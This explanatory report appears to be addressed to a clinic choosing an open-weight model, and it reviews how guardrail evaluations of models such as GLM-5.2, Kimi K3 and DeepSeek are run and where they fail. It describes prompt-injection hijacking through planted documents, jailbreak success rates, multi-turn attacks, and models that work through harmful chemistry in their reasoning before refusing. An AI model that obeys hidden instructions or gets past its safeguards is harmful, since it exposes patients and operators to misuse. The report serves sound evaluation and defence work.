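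Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. But the model had up to 300 chances to refuse within each task, so the finding is stronger than ten tasks alone would make it.

CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when a request is not openly malicious. The model seems to respond more to the stated purpose than to the task requested. This matters for the clinic too, because patients do not always say why they want to know something. A model might refuse a question from someone who mentions suicide but answer the same question from someone who doesn't. The engineer should therefore include test questions about medicines in which the patient gives no reason for asking.

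Whether GLM-5.2 should have refused the exploit tasks is debatable. Security researchers build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, thinks people overstate the benefit to defenders. He told reporters that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week. CAISI gives no over-refusal rate, so its results don't show whether GLM-5.2 also refuses legitimate requests.

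GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, so its 21.4% is close to what an attacker would get from the downloaded model without altering it. An attacker who trained it further might get more.

The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong answers would look as dangerous as one that gave right ones. The test also can't show why GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the American models. Z.ai may have trained it less thoroughly to refuse, or may have set different limits on what it should answer. Only Z.ai could say which, and it could do so in a model card.

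The best news for the clinic is that none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Some were hidden in documents, much as a hostile instruction might reach the clinic in a patient's letter. Z.ai's documentation does not report how well the model resists hijacking, so a deployer who rejected every model without published hijacking results would have rejected one that did rather well.

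CAISI calls its safeguard results a "lower bound" on misuse because it only prompted the models and did not remove their refusals. All 30 jailbreaks were public, so an attacker who wrote new ones might also have done better.

### Why SaferAI saw no refusals

SaferAI tested the same model and got a seemingly very different result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

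There are three obvious explanations for the difference: how each tester reached the model, how they worded the tasks, and which tasks they chose.

CAISI tested downloaded weights. If SaferAI used Z.ai's hosted service, any filters there would have made refusals more common, which would make its result more surprising. The difference in access could explain the missing refusals only if Z.ai's service ran the model with different instructions or a different version of the weights.

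The wording of the requests explains much more of the difference. In a single study, using the same copy of the model on the same servers, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of the exploit tasks. SaferAI's hacking tasks seem to have resembled the exploit tasks, so the two testers probably agree about hacking.

A single refusal rate can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 90% of openly malicious requests and no neutrally worded tasks. Its refusal rate would be 67.5% on a test with 30 of the first and 10 of the second, and zero on a test with only neutral tasks. Both figures would be correct, but a deployer would learn little from either without knowing how the requests were worded.

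The choice of tasks probably explains most of the remaining difference. On biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, which implies that it declined some of them, but SaferAI saw no refusals. SaferAI's questions may have been milder, or more like exam questions than requests for help. The two testers may also have scored partial answers differently, since CAISI counted only "fully compliant" answers and a model can give less than that without refusing. Checking these explanations would require SaferAI's questions and the model's answers.

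A headline saying that GLM-5.2 "refuses nothing" would therefore be wrong. A headline saying that it "refuses most malicious requests" would also be wrong if readers took that to mean the model won't help hackers.

### DeepSeek, a year earlier

CAISI's earlier study of Chinese models, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions as those built on leading American models.

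DeepSeek had published its own assessment of the original R1 in *Nature* the same month. It rated the model's safety as moderate, similar to that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said its risk-control system made the model considerably safer. That system is a filter separate from the model, so the higher rating does not apply to a self-hosted copy.

The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different releases of R1 and DeepSeek was comparing it with other models on tests that DeepSeek chose. But few deployers who read the "moderate" rating would have expected the next release to answer 94% of malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used. Readers can interpret a rating in words very differently, which is a good reason to prefer a model card that gives numbers.

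The studies behind R1-0528's 94% and GLM-5.2's much lower rate are too different to show that Chinese open-weight models became much safer in under a year. The July assessment allows a fairer comparison because it applied the same tests to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese models it had evaluated. The developer therefore seems to matter as well as the release date, and a deployer should be wary of any claim about what "Chinese models" or "open models" refuse.

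### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's next model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. It mainly covers what the model can do.

One part was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 2% to 40%, so the average number of steps is a better guide. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and UK AISI and CAISI say it was built to include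 a route for the attacker.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in the July assessment of that model. A change in the set-up or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference, which suggests that deployers should ignore gaps of two or three points between separate reports. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

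On guardrails, UK AISI and CAISI report only that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. They give no refusal rate, and they did not test openly malicious requests, agent hijacking or biology. The result matches what CAISI and SaferAI found in GLM-5.2 on similar tasks. It doesn't show whether Kimi K3 would refuse a self-described criminal or how it would respond to a patient in distress.

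Z.ai disclosed more about GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find and exploit security flaws, and warned that it was very good at this. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. This release was more cautious than GLM-5.2's, but these steps don't show how well the controls worked. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the finished model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

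### Comparisons among open models only

All eight models in Cisco's November 2025 study were open-weight, which avoids the problem of comparing open models with closed ones. The attack success rate averaged 13% for single prompts and 64% for conversations. In conversations, it ranged from 26% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 93% for Mistral's Large-2. For every model, attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as with single prompts.

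Chang and colleagues connect these differences to each developer's apparent priorities. They describe Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 as focused on capability, and found them more vulnerable over several turns than Gemma 3, which they consider more oriented towards safety. If this were generally true, a deployer could learn something about a model's guardrails from its developer's stated priorities, and documentation would be more useful than the thin model cards suggest.

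Eight models are too few to establish this. Gemma 3 was also by far the smallest of the three, and a very small model may fail to give a harmful answer because it loses track of a long conversation. Cisco would have to test large and small models from the same developer to tell the two explanations apart.

The two broadest sources, Gray Swan's tracker and the Artificial Analysis safety index, are useful for making a shortlist because each gives many models the same test. The individual results are more useful to a clinic than the overall rank, because both sources concentrate on severe harms such as weapons, and a model could handle those well and still give bad advice about medicines.

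### Filters on one side only

Comparisons between open and closed models are harder, because a tester has to decide whether to leave the closed model's filters on. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards switched off. For its tests of safeguards and hijacking, it used the publicly available versions, with classifiers on where the developer had set them up. The open-weight models had no added filters in either case.

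Suppose a closed model's training makes it refuse 80% of malicious requests, and its filters catch 80% of the rest, so 4% get a harmful answer. An open-weight model with the same training but no filters would give a harmful answer to 20%. A tester would find five times as many harmful answers from the open model, although a deployer might close most of the gap by installing a guard model.

| Comparison | Filters on the closed models | What it compares fairly |
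|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and American models: capability | Off | The models themselves |
| GLM-5.2 and American models: safeguards and hijacking | On | A hosted service and a bare download |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | No closed models | Trained safeguards |
| Kimi K3 and American models | Off | Capability; guardrails not compared |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude | On | A hosted service and a model with weaker safeguards |
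| Cisco's eight open-weight models | No closed models | Resistance to the same attacker |

The table omits SaferAI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 because The Next Web does not report which filters were active. Hosted Claude models normally come with filters, which may account for part of the difference.

Even the capability comparisons aren't perfectly equal, because CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, and a model that refuses some tasks scores below its real ability. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 shows how large this effect can be. If the American models refused any hacking tasks that GLM-5.2 attempted, the gap in ability between them and GLM-5.2 is wider than the scores show.

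An unequal comparison can still be the right one for a particular decision. If the clinic is choosing between a hosted service with filters and an open-weight model without them, it should compare them in that form, since that is what its patients would use. If it is choosing among ten open-weight models, it needs results without filters for all ten. If it plans to add its own guard model, no published comparison applies, because nobody else has tested that combination.

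The unequal tests are poor evidence for the general claim that developers train open-weight models less carefully than closed ones. OpenAI's safety training for gpt-oss is evidence against it. A proper test would compare open and closed models with all filters off. CAISI could run one, since it evidently has access to closed models in that state.

### Who ran the tests

All of these testers are independent in that they did not develop the open-weight models they tested, but most still have some interest in the outcome.

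CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. When it published its study of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The agency also works with American developers, whose cooperation it presumably needs to test their models without filters. A reader might fairly suspect it of being hard on Chinese models, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 is some evidence against that. CAISI reported several findings in the model's favour, such as its resistance to hijacking, that a hostile tester could have left out.

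Gray Swan, like Cisco, sells AI security. Its co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which matters because Gray Swan's tracker covers models from many developers. Artificial Analysis sells its research to companies that buy or build AI. SaferAI is a non-profit, but Papadatos argues publicly against releasing dangerous capabilities as open weights, and SaferAI's finding supports his case. Anthropic has the most direct interest, since customers who reject GLM-5.3 might buy Claude instead.

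Testers with an interest in the result are more likely to influence it by choosing what to measure than by misreporting the numbers, so their figures may still be accurate. Cisco chose multi-turn attacks, where models do badly, and Anthropic compared a model it doesn't sell with safeguarded versions of models it does sell. Agreement between testers with different interests is therefore more convincing than any one tester's reputation.

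Testers mostly agree about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. CAISI put it level with Opus 4.6. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, places it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rates it as less reliable. Irregular also found that the model made progress on open-ended research tasks but finished none. AISI's estimate of a lag of four to seven months is consistent with both assessments. Two testers also found that the model attempts hacking tasks without refusing.

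The finding that would matter most to the clinic has no such support. Only CAISI has published hijacking results for GLM-5.2, and its benchmark is private, so other testers can't repeat it exactly. They could write a similar test, as could the clinic's engineer, using her fake letters and fake appointment system. If she also saw no successful attacks, that would be a second result from someone with no model to sell, based on the kind of document her chatbot will read.

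## Does an attack success rate measure the strength of a guardrail?

If the clinic's engineer hides hostile instructions in 50 fake letters, she can easily count the failures, because the model either changes an appointment or leaves it alone. Harmful answers are harder to count, because somebody has to decide whether a joke about a forbidden subject, or a set of instructions that wouldn't work, shows that the guardrail failed. Two graders can therefore get different attack success rates from the same answers.

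### Where the definition of harm comes from

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming language models, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the grading model (some papers did more than one of these). The review covers papers from academic venues, so the proportions may differ for tests by companies and government institutes.

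Borrowed test material may not match the harm a tester wants to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two would clearly be allowed, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of the successes it counted may have been answers that the rules allowed.

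Even with well-chosen prompts, graders can judge an answer by whether the model did what it was asked or by whether the result could hurt anyone. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model was asked for fake news and wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

Whether a model complies with a harmful request is usually a better measure of its guardrail than whether its answer would work. Suppose a small model readily agrees to explain how to build a weapon but gets the details wrong. Its guardrail has failed, although nobody could use the answer. A grader that counts only workable instructions would give this model a low attack success rate, and the rate would jump when the developer released a more capable version with the same weak safety training. A government worried about weapons still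 needs to know whether the answers work. A clinic needs to know both, because a model can also harm a patient by answering an innocent question with the wrong dose.

### Eight graders and one set of answers

Wan and colleagues also tested how much the grader matters. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the public set reused most often by the papers in their review. They used these requests in two kinds of attack on two Llama models, then gave all 2,080 answers to eight graders from the reviewed papers.

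One of the researchers read the 1,040 answers from the first attack and labelled 48 of them (4.6%) as successes. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, she counted an answer as a success if it gave any steps towards the goal, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. She labelled the attack a failure when a model agreed to help make a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce.

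A grader's success count is the 48 human-labelled successes, minus the ones it missed, plus its false positives. Word matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, missed 7 and had 27 false positives, so its count was 68. The table gives the same calculation for four other graders.

| Grader | Missed | False alarms | Total counted | Attack success rate | Human-labelled successes found |
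|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 7 | 27 | 68 | 6.5% | 41 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 | 3.2% | 27 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 | 5.6% | 13 |
| GPT-4o, scoring harm from 1 to 5 | 16 | 16 | 48 | 4.6% | 32 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 47 | 4.5% | 39 |

An attack success rate can't show whether a grader is any good, because a grader can match the human's total while counting different answers. OpenAI Moderation's rate of 5.6% was closer to the human's 4.6% than word matching's 6.5% was, but the human agreed with only 13 of OpenAI Moderation's 58 successes. The 1-to-5 grader got exactly the human total, but a third of the answers it counted were ones the human had not.

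Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of a grader. So few attacks succeeded that a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human on 95.4% of the answers, more than OpenAI Moderation's 92.3%. Wan and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21, and the yes-or-no grader with written criteria scored highest, at 0.81.

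Some of the errors have simple causes. The word-matching list has 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer that contains either one counts as a refusal. Word matching would also record a successful attack if a model responded to a suicidal patient with sympathy and a crisis line number without using any of the phrases. The HarmBench classifier received only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so it could not detect harmful material that came later.

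OpenAI Moderation judged each answer without the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, the subject of 23 of the 35 successes it missed. Wan and colleagues tried a ninth grading tool but left it out of the comparison because it flagged only three answers, none of them among the 48. That tool detects toxic language, which harmful instructions seldom contain.

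### Opposite rankings of the same two models

A human judged that the first attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a small difference. Llama-3 looks more robust than Llama-2 when the HarmBench classifier is the judge (4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3), but less robust when OpenAI Moderation is (3.5% and 7.7%).

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and 14 of those involved misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human had not, and word matching identified 32 of them as refusals. A significance test would not have revealed OpenAI Moderation's mistake. It did flag more answers from Llama-3, mostly because of what the model mentioned while refusing, and the difference was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons.

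The reversal also occurs with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which a rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT graded the attack, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A tester can also change the rate by keeping the same grader and moving the cutoff for success. The 1-to-5 grader in the table counts an answer as a success if its harm score is at least 3, which gives 4.6%. Some papers in the review count only the maximum score, which lowers the rate to 1.3%. Another GPT-4o grader, which scored answers from 0 to 10, was much less sensitive to the cutoff because most of its scores were close to one end of the scale. A tester who uses a scale should report the cutoff, and preferably how many answers got each score.

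Large differences are more trustworthy. All eight graders found the second attack far more effective than the first, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker showed that attackers could hijack Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A different grader would be very unlikely to reverse that result, but might reverse a lead of two or three points on a harmful-content test.

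Wan and colleagues' study relies on one annotator's labels, which the researchers treat as a reference point, not the truth. The models date from 2023 and 2024, the requests are all in English and come from a single set, and GPT-4o is no longer a recent grader. The researchers also left a list of hazard categories out of the prompt for Llama Guard 3, a classifier, which may have affected its results. The study is good evidence that graders disagree in ways that matter, but these limits make it a poor basis for choosing a grader for a current model.

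### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

A tester who knows how often a grader is wrong can try to correct for it. Let *α* be the true attack success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the tester grades one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate to expect from the grader is:

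*r* = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Rearranging this gives the corrected rate:

*α* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

Across both Llama models, the HarmBench classifier flagged 27 of the 48 successes, so *t* is 0.5625. It wrongly flagged 6 of the 992 other answers, so *f* is about 0.006. Putting the classifier's 3.2% success rate into the formula gives 4.6%, the same as the human's figure. The two must match because *t* and *f* were calculated from the same human labels as that figure.

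The correction fails if the tester applies these average error rates to each model separately. The corrected rates are 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3, but the human found 4.2% and 5.0%. The classifier caught 17 of 22 successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama-3, so the average is wrong for both. The correction therefore widened a gap between the models that the human had not found. The tester can fix this by labeling a sample of answers from each model.

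A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each model and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the grader caught 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second model. In a similar real case, two graders in one study frequently mistook Claude 2.1's unusual but safe way of responding for harm.

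The formula is also unreliable when *t* and *f* are close together, because dividing by their small difference magnifies any error. For OpenAI Moderation the difference is about 0.23, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes more than four points in the corrected rate. If the measured rate is lower than *f*, the formula gives a negative answer.

False alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the clinic's grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and 1% of the model's answers are actually harmful. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers will be harmless. Repeated attempts make false alarms a much bigger problem. If the engineer sends each request 50 times and counts the attack as successful when any answer is flagged, independent false alarms at the same 2% rate would produce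 a measured rate of about 64% for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

It is better for a nurse to read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest than to label a random sample of all the answers, because 100 random answers might include only five harmful ones, too few to estimate *t*. Suppose the grader flags 40 of 1,000 answers and the nurse confirms that 25 are harmful. She then reads 200 of the other 960 and finds two harmful ones, which suggests there are about ten among all 960. The estimated total is 35, or 3.5%, and the engineer doesn't need the formula. The estimate is still rough, since it depends partly on two answers.

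### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. They use the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The comparison would not show which treatment was better, however many patients took part. Comparing two red-team tests that allow different numbers of attempts is flawed in the same way. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each test must accurately measure what it is supposed to measure.

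Comparisons between kinds of harm often fail to meet the first condition. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests about weapons and 2% of requests about self-harm, its guardrails might be weaker for weapons, or the requests about weapons might be harder to recognise as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another.

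The comparison does make sense if the requests for each harm reflect what people ask in practice. The two rates then show how often real requests of each kind get a harmful answer, but not which guardrail is stronger in any other sense. After a trial period, the clinic could draw its test questions from patients' conversations, provided it protected their privacy.

The Llama results show that a comparison between two models can be unfair even when both take an identical test. A fair comparison can sometimes use different tests. For example, a clinic with English-speaking and French-speaking patients needs one definition of a harmful answer, but it should write the questions separately in each language because English and French speakers describe distress differently.

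These conditions rule out some comparisons. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives the share of safe answers to OpenAI's own requests, and Cisco's study gives attack success rates on Cisco's requests. Because the requests and graders were different, subtracting one set of figures from 100 doesn't make the two sets comparable enough to merge into a single ranking.

### Harmful reasoning behind a safe answer

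A grader that reads only the final answer can miss harmful material in the reasoning before it. In Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, refused a request about making a prohibited substance, but its reasoning worked through the chemistry in detail.

The study first gave four models standard public tests and averaged the results into a score out of 100. It then had an AI agent invent new attacks and revise the ones that failed. In this second test, it counted harmful material in the models' reasoning as well as in their answers.

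| Model | Standard tests | Adaptive attacks, reasoning included |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 95 | 90 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 94 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79 | 35 |

The second column depends on both changes, so it does not show how much of the drop came from grading the reasoning. The researchers could find out by regrading the attacks on the final answers alone. Each model also faced only about 12 attacks in each of five areas, so one more success would move the score for that area by about eight points. Ubicloud commissioned the study. The researchers tested the models through hosted services, so a downloaded copy might behave differently.

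The clinic can hide the model's reasoning from its patients, but anyone who runs the weights at home can read it. If the reasoning already contains a full explanation, a refusal afterward does not keep that information from them.

### Test prompts the model may have seen in training

In the same study, three of the four models refused 96–99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which has been public since 2024. The models may refuse harmful requests very reliably, or their developers may have trained them on these particular ones. Ubicloud points out that we can't tell which from the score.

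A developer can accidentally contaminate a test, for example by training on web pages that quote it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer that runs the same test on two versions of a system, unaware that the newer version was trained on it. Any improvement in the score is then meaningless. A deployer could make the same mistake when deciding whether to upgrade. Contamination also affects tests of over-refusal, because a model that has learned to answer the harmless questions in a public set may still refuse patients' other harmless questions.

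One way to check for contamination is to write new requests that match the public ones in subject and difficulty. If a model refuses 98% of the public requests and 80% of the new ones, contamination is a likely explanation. If the two sets don't match, the drop can have other causes. The gpt-oss models did much worse on OpenAI's newer set of requests than on its older one, but the newer requests were also more realistic, so the drop is not evidence that the models had seen the older set.

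Scale AI could help readers spot contamination by publishing separate scores for its public and private FORTRESS prompts, as long as the two sets are equally difficult. Testers can keep prompts hidden from the developer of an open-weight model by running the model offline, whereas prompts sent to a hosted model reach the vendor's servers the first time anyone uses them.

### Good scores that do not survive an attack

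Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot AI's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests under attack. A deployer who had tested only direct requests would have thought the model's guardrails were excellent.

Both figures can be correct. The lower one is a reasonable guide to what happens when someone asks on impulse and gives up after a refusal, as most of the clinic's patients who ask for something dangerous probably do. The higher one is the worst result the researchers report, and some attacks require access that a deployer can withhold from users. The engineer should find out whether a published attack would work through the clinic's chat window before she rejects a model because of it.

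Guardrails can also weaken gradually under sustained pressure. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker showed this in safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A single attack success rate doesn't measure how quickly they weaken.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ranks models by the cost of breaking their safeguards. This is closer than an attack success rate to what people ordinarily mean by strength, just as a safe's rating might depend on how long it resists a burglar. But FAR.AI still has to decide which answers count as harmful help, so measuring cost also requires a good grader.

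### Evidence that would settle the question

Testers could make attack success rates much more informative with methods that already exist. They could agree on a written definition of each harm and state whether an attack counts as successful when the model tries to help but fails. Wan and colleagues also recommend reporting the grader's exact prompt, version and cutoff, and checking whether the conclusion holds with a second grader. Testers may never agree on a definition for contested harms, such as hate speech, but they could publish the answers and labels, as Wan and colleagues have done, so that readers can apply their own definitions. If the answers are too dangerous to publish, an outside expert could check them privately.

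The labels should cover a sample from every model in the comparison. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreak studies rarely check how a grader's performance varies between models, even though such variation can reverse a ranking. The testers should also keep some prompts private, and replace them when they have reason to think a developer has seen them.

It is much harder to establish whether a model with a high attack success rate contributes to more harm in practice, because a successful jailbreak is only weak evidence of that. In July 2026, the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. But Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report based on a BBC report, notes that Mindgard did not show whether the dangerous answers would work.

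Știrile ProTV reports that Anthropic found and stopped attempts to use one of its models for activities that could have supported the development of biological weapons. To connect such cases with test scores, researchers would need to know how many people tried to misuse each of several models, how many got useful help, and how each model had scored beforehand. Vendors of hosted models could supply some of this data from their logs. It is much harder to collect for open-weight models because no single organisation can see what people do with their own copies.

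A deployer can do a small version of this with its own users. Suppose the clinic's patients ask five harmful questions a week, or about 260 a year, and the model gave harmful answers to 3% of the harmful questions in the engineer's test. The engineer should expect about eight harmful answers a year. If a nurse reads the year's conversations and finds 25, the test questions were probably easier for the model than the ones patients ask, and the engineer can use the 25 failures to write better test questions before she tests the next model.

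## Is the model that was tested the model that is deployed?

The engineer tested one copy of the model, with one system prompt and one set of sampling settings. By the time patients use the chatbot, she may have switched to a smaller copy to save memory, rewritten the system prompt and connected the chatbot to the appointment system. Any of these changes could alter how the model responds to harmful requests, even if she didn't intend to change its guardrails. Published results usually come from a setup even less like the clinic's, because somebody else chose the copy, the prompt and the settings.

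### Compression to fewer bits

Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. In a 4-bit copy, each weight can take only 16 values, and the model is about a quarter of its original size. Most chat models that run on laptops and phones are 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer.

People who make these copies usually check that the model still writes well, but assume that it still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, including the originals. In nine of them, writing quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a Llama model with a billion parameters, whose quality score rose by 8 points after compression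 with GPTQ. None of the models was larger than about 7 billion parameters, and language models did the grading, although a second grader confirmed all nine cases.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three small models on 400 jailbreak prompts. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy's refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it was no better at recognising harm. The other two models showed no clear change on these prompts.

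Kaya and Kadadekar both tested a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B, with opposite results. Kaya's copy complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often than the original, while Kadadekar's refused harmful requests 20.9 points less often. Their different prompts may explain part of the conflict. Kaya's experiments suggest that the effect also depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs between copies made by different methods. When Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights or replaced them with equally large random ones, the copies on average behaved much like the original. When Kaya instead halved or doubled the real errors, the change in behaviour shrank or grew with them. A deployer cannot identify the pattern of errors from a model card that lists a copy only as "4-bit".

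Compression may weaken the guardrails of larger models less. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that it raised attack success by 3.0 to 4.4 points in a 7-billion-parameter model but slightly lowered it in a 13-billion-parameter one. Two models are not enough to establish a rule, and neither is close in size to the largest open-weight models. Kaya recommends 8-bit copies where memory allows, since none of those in the study changed behaviour significantly. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 come from an 8-bit copy, so a clinic that runs a 4-bit copy would need its own test results.

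### Chat template and system prompt

A model learns to refuse from conversations formatted with a particular chat template, so it may refuse less reliably when the same words are formatted differently. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured this on the harmful requests in HarmBench in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*.

| Attack success rate | Usual template | Without markers for who is speaking | Plain-text layout |
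|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 22.3% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 48.8% | 33.9% |

Some of the increase may be nonsense that the grader mistook for harm. When *ASCII Attack* (2026) bypassed one model's template, 246 of the model's 320 answers to attack prompts were degenerate text. The attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 19.7% as measured by one grader, but fell from 25.6% to 13.4% as measured by another. An engineer who sees a jump after changing the template should read the answers before deciding that the guardrail has failed.

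She may also change the template without knowing it. Most model files contain their own template, but the program that ran this model supplied a different one and gave users no way to see it. The researchers detected the hidden template by sending the same prompt with and without it and comparing the token counts. An update to such a program could change a model's refusals even if the weights stayed the same.

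The system prompt is easier to see, and a deployer naturally expects a stricter one to make the chatbot safer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, examined whether such prompts improve a model's judgement or simply make it refuse more of everything. They gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, each at three levels of detail. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, they calculate:

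*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is harmful.

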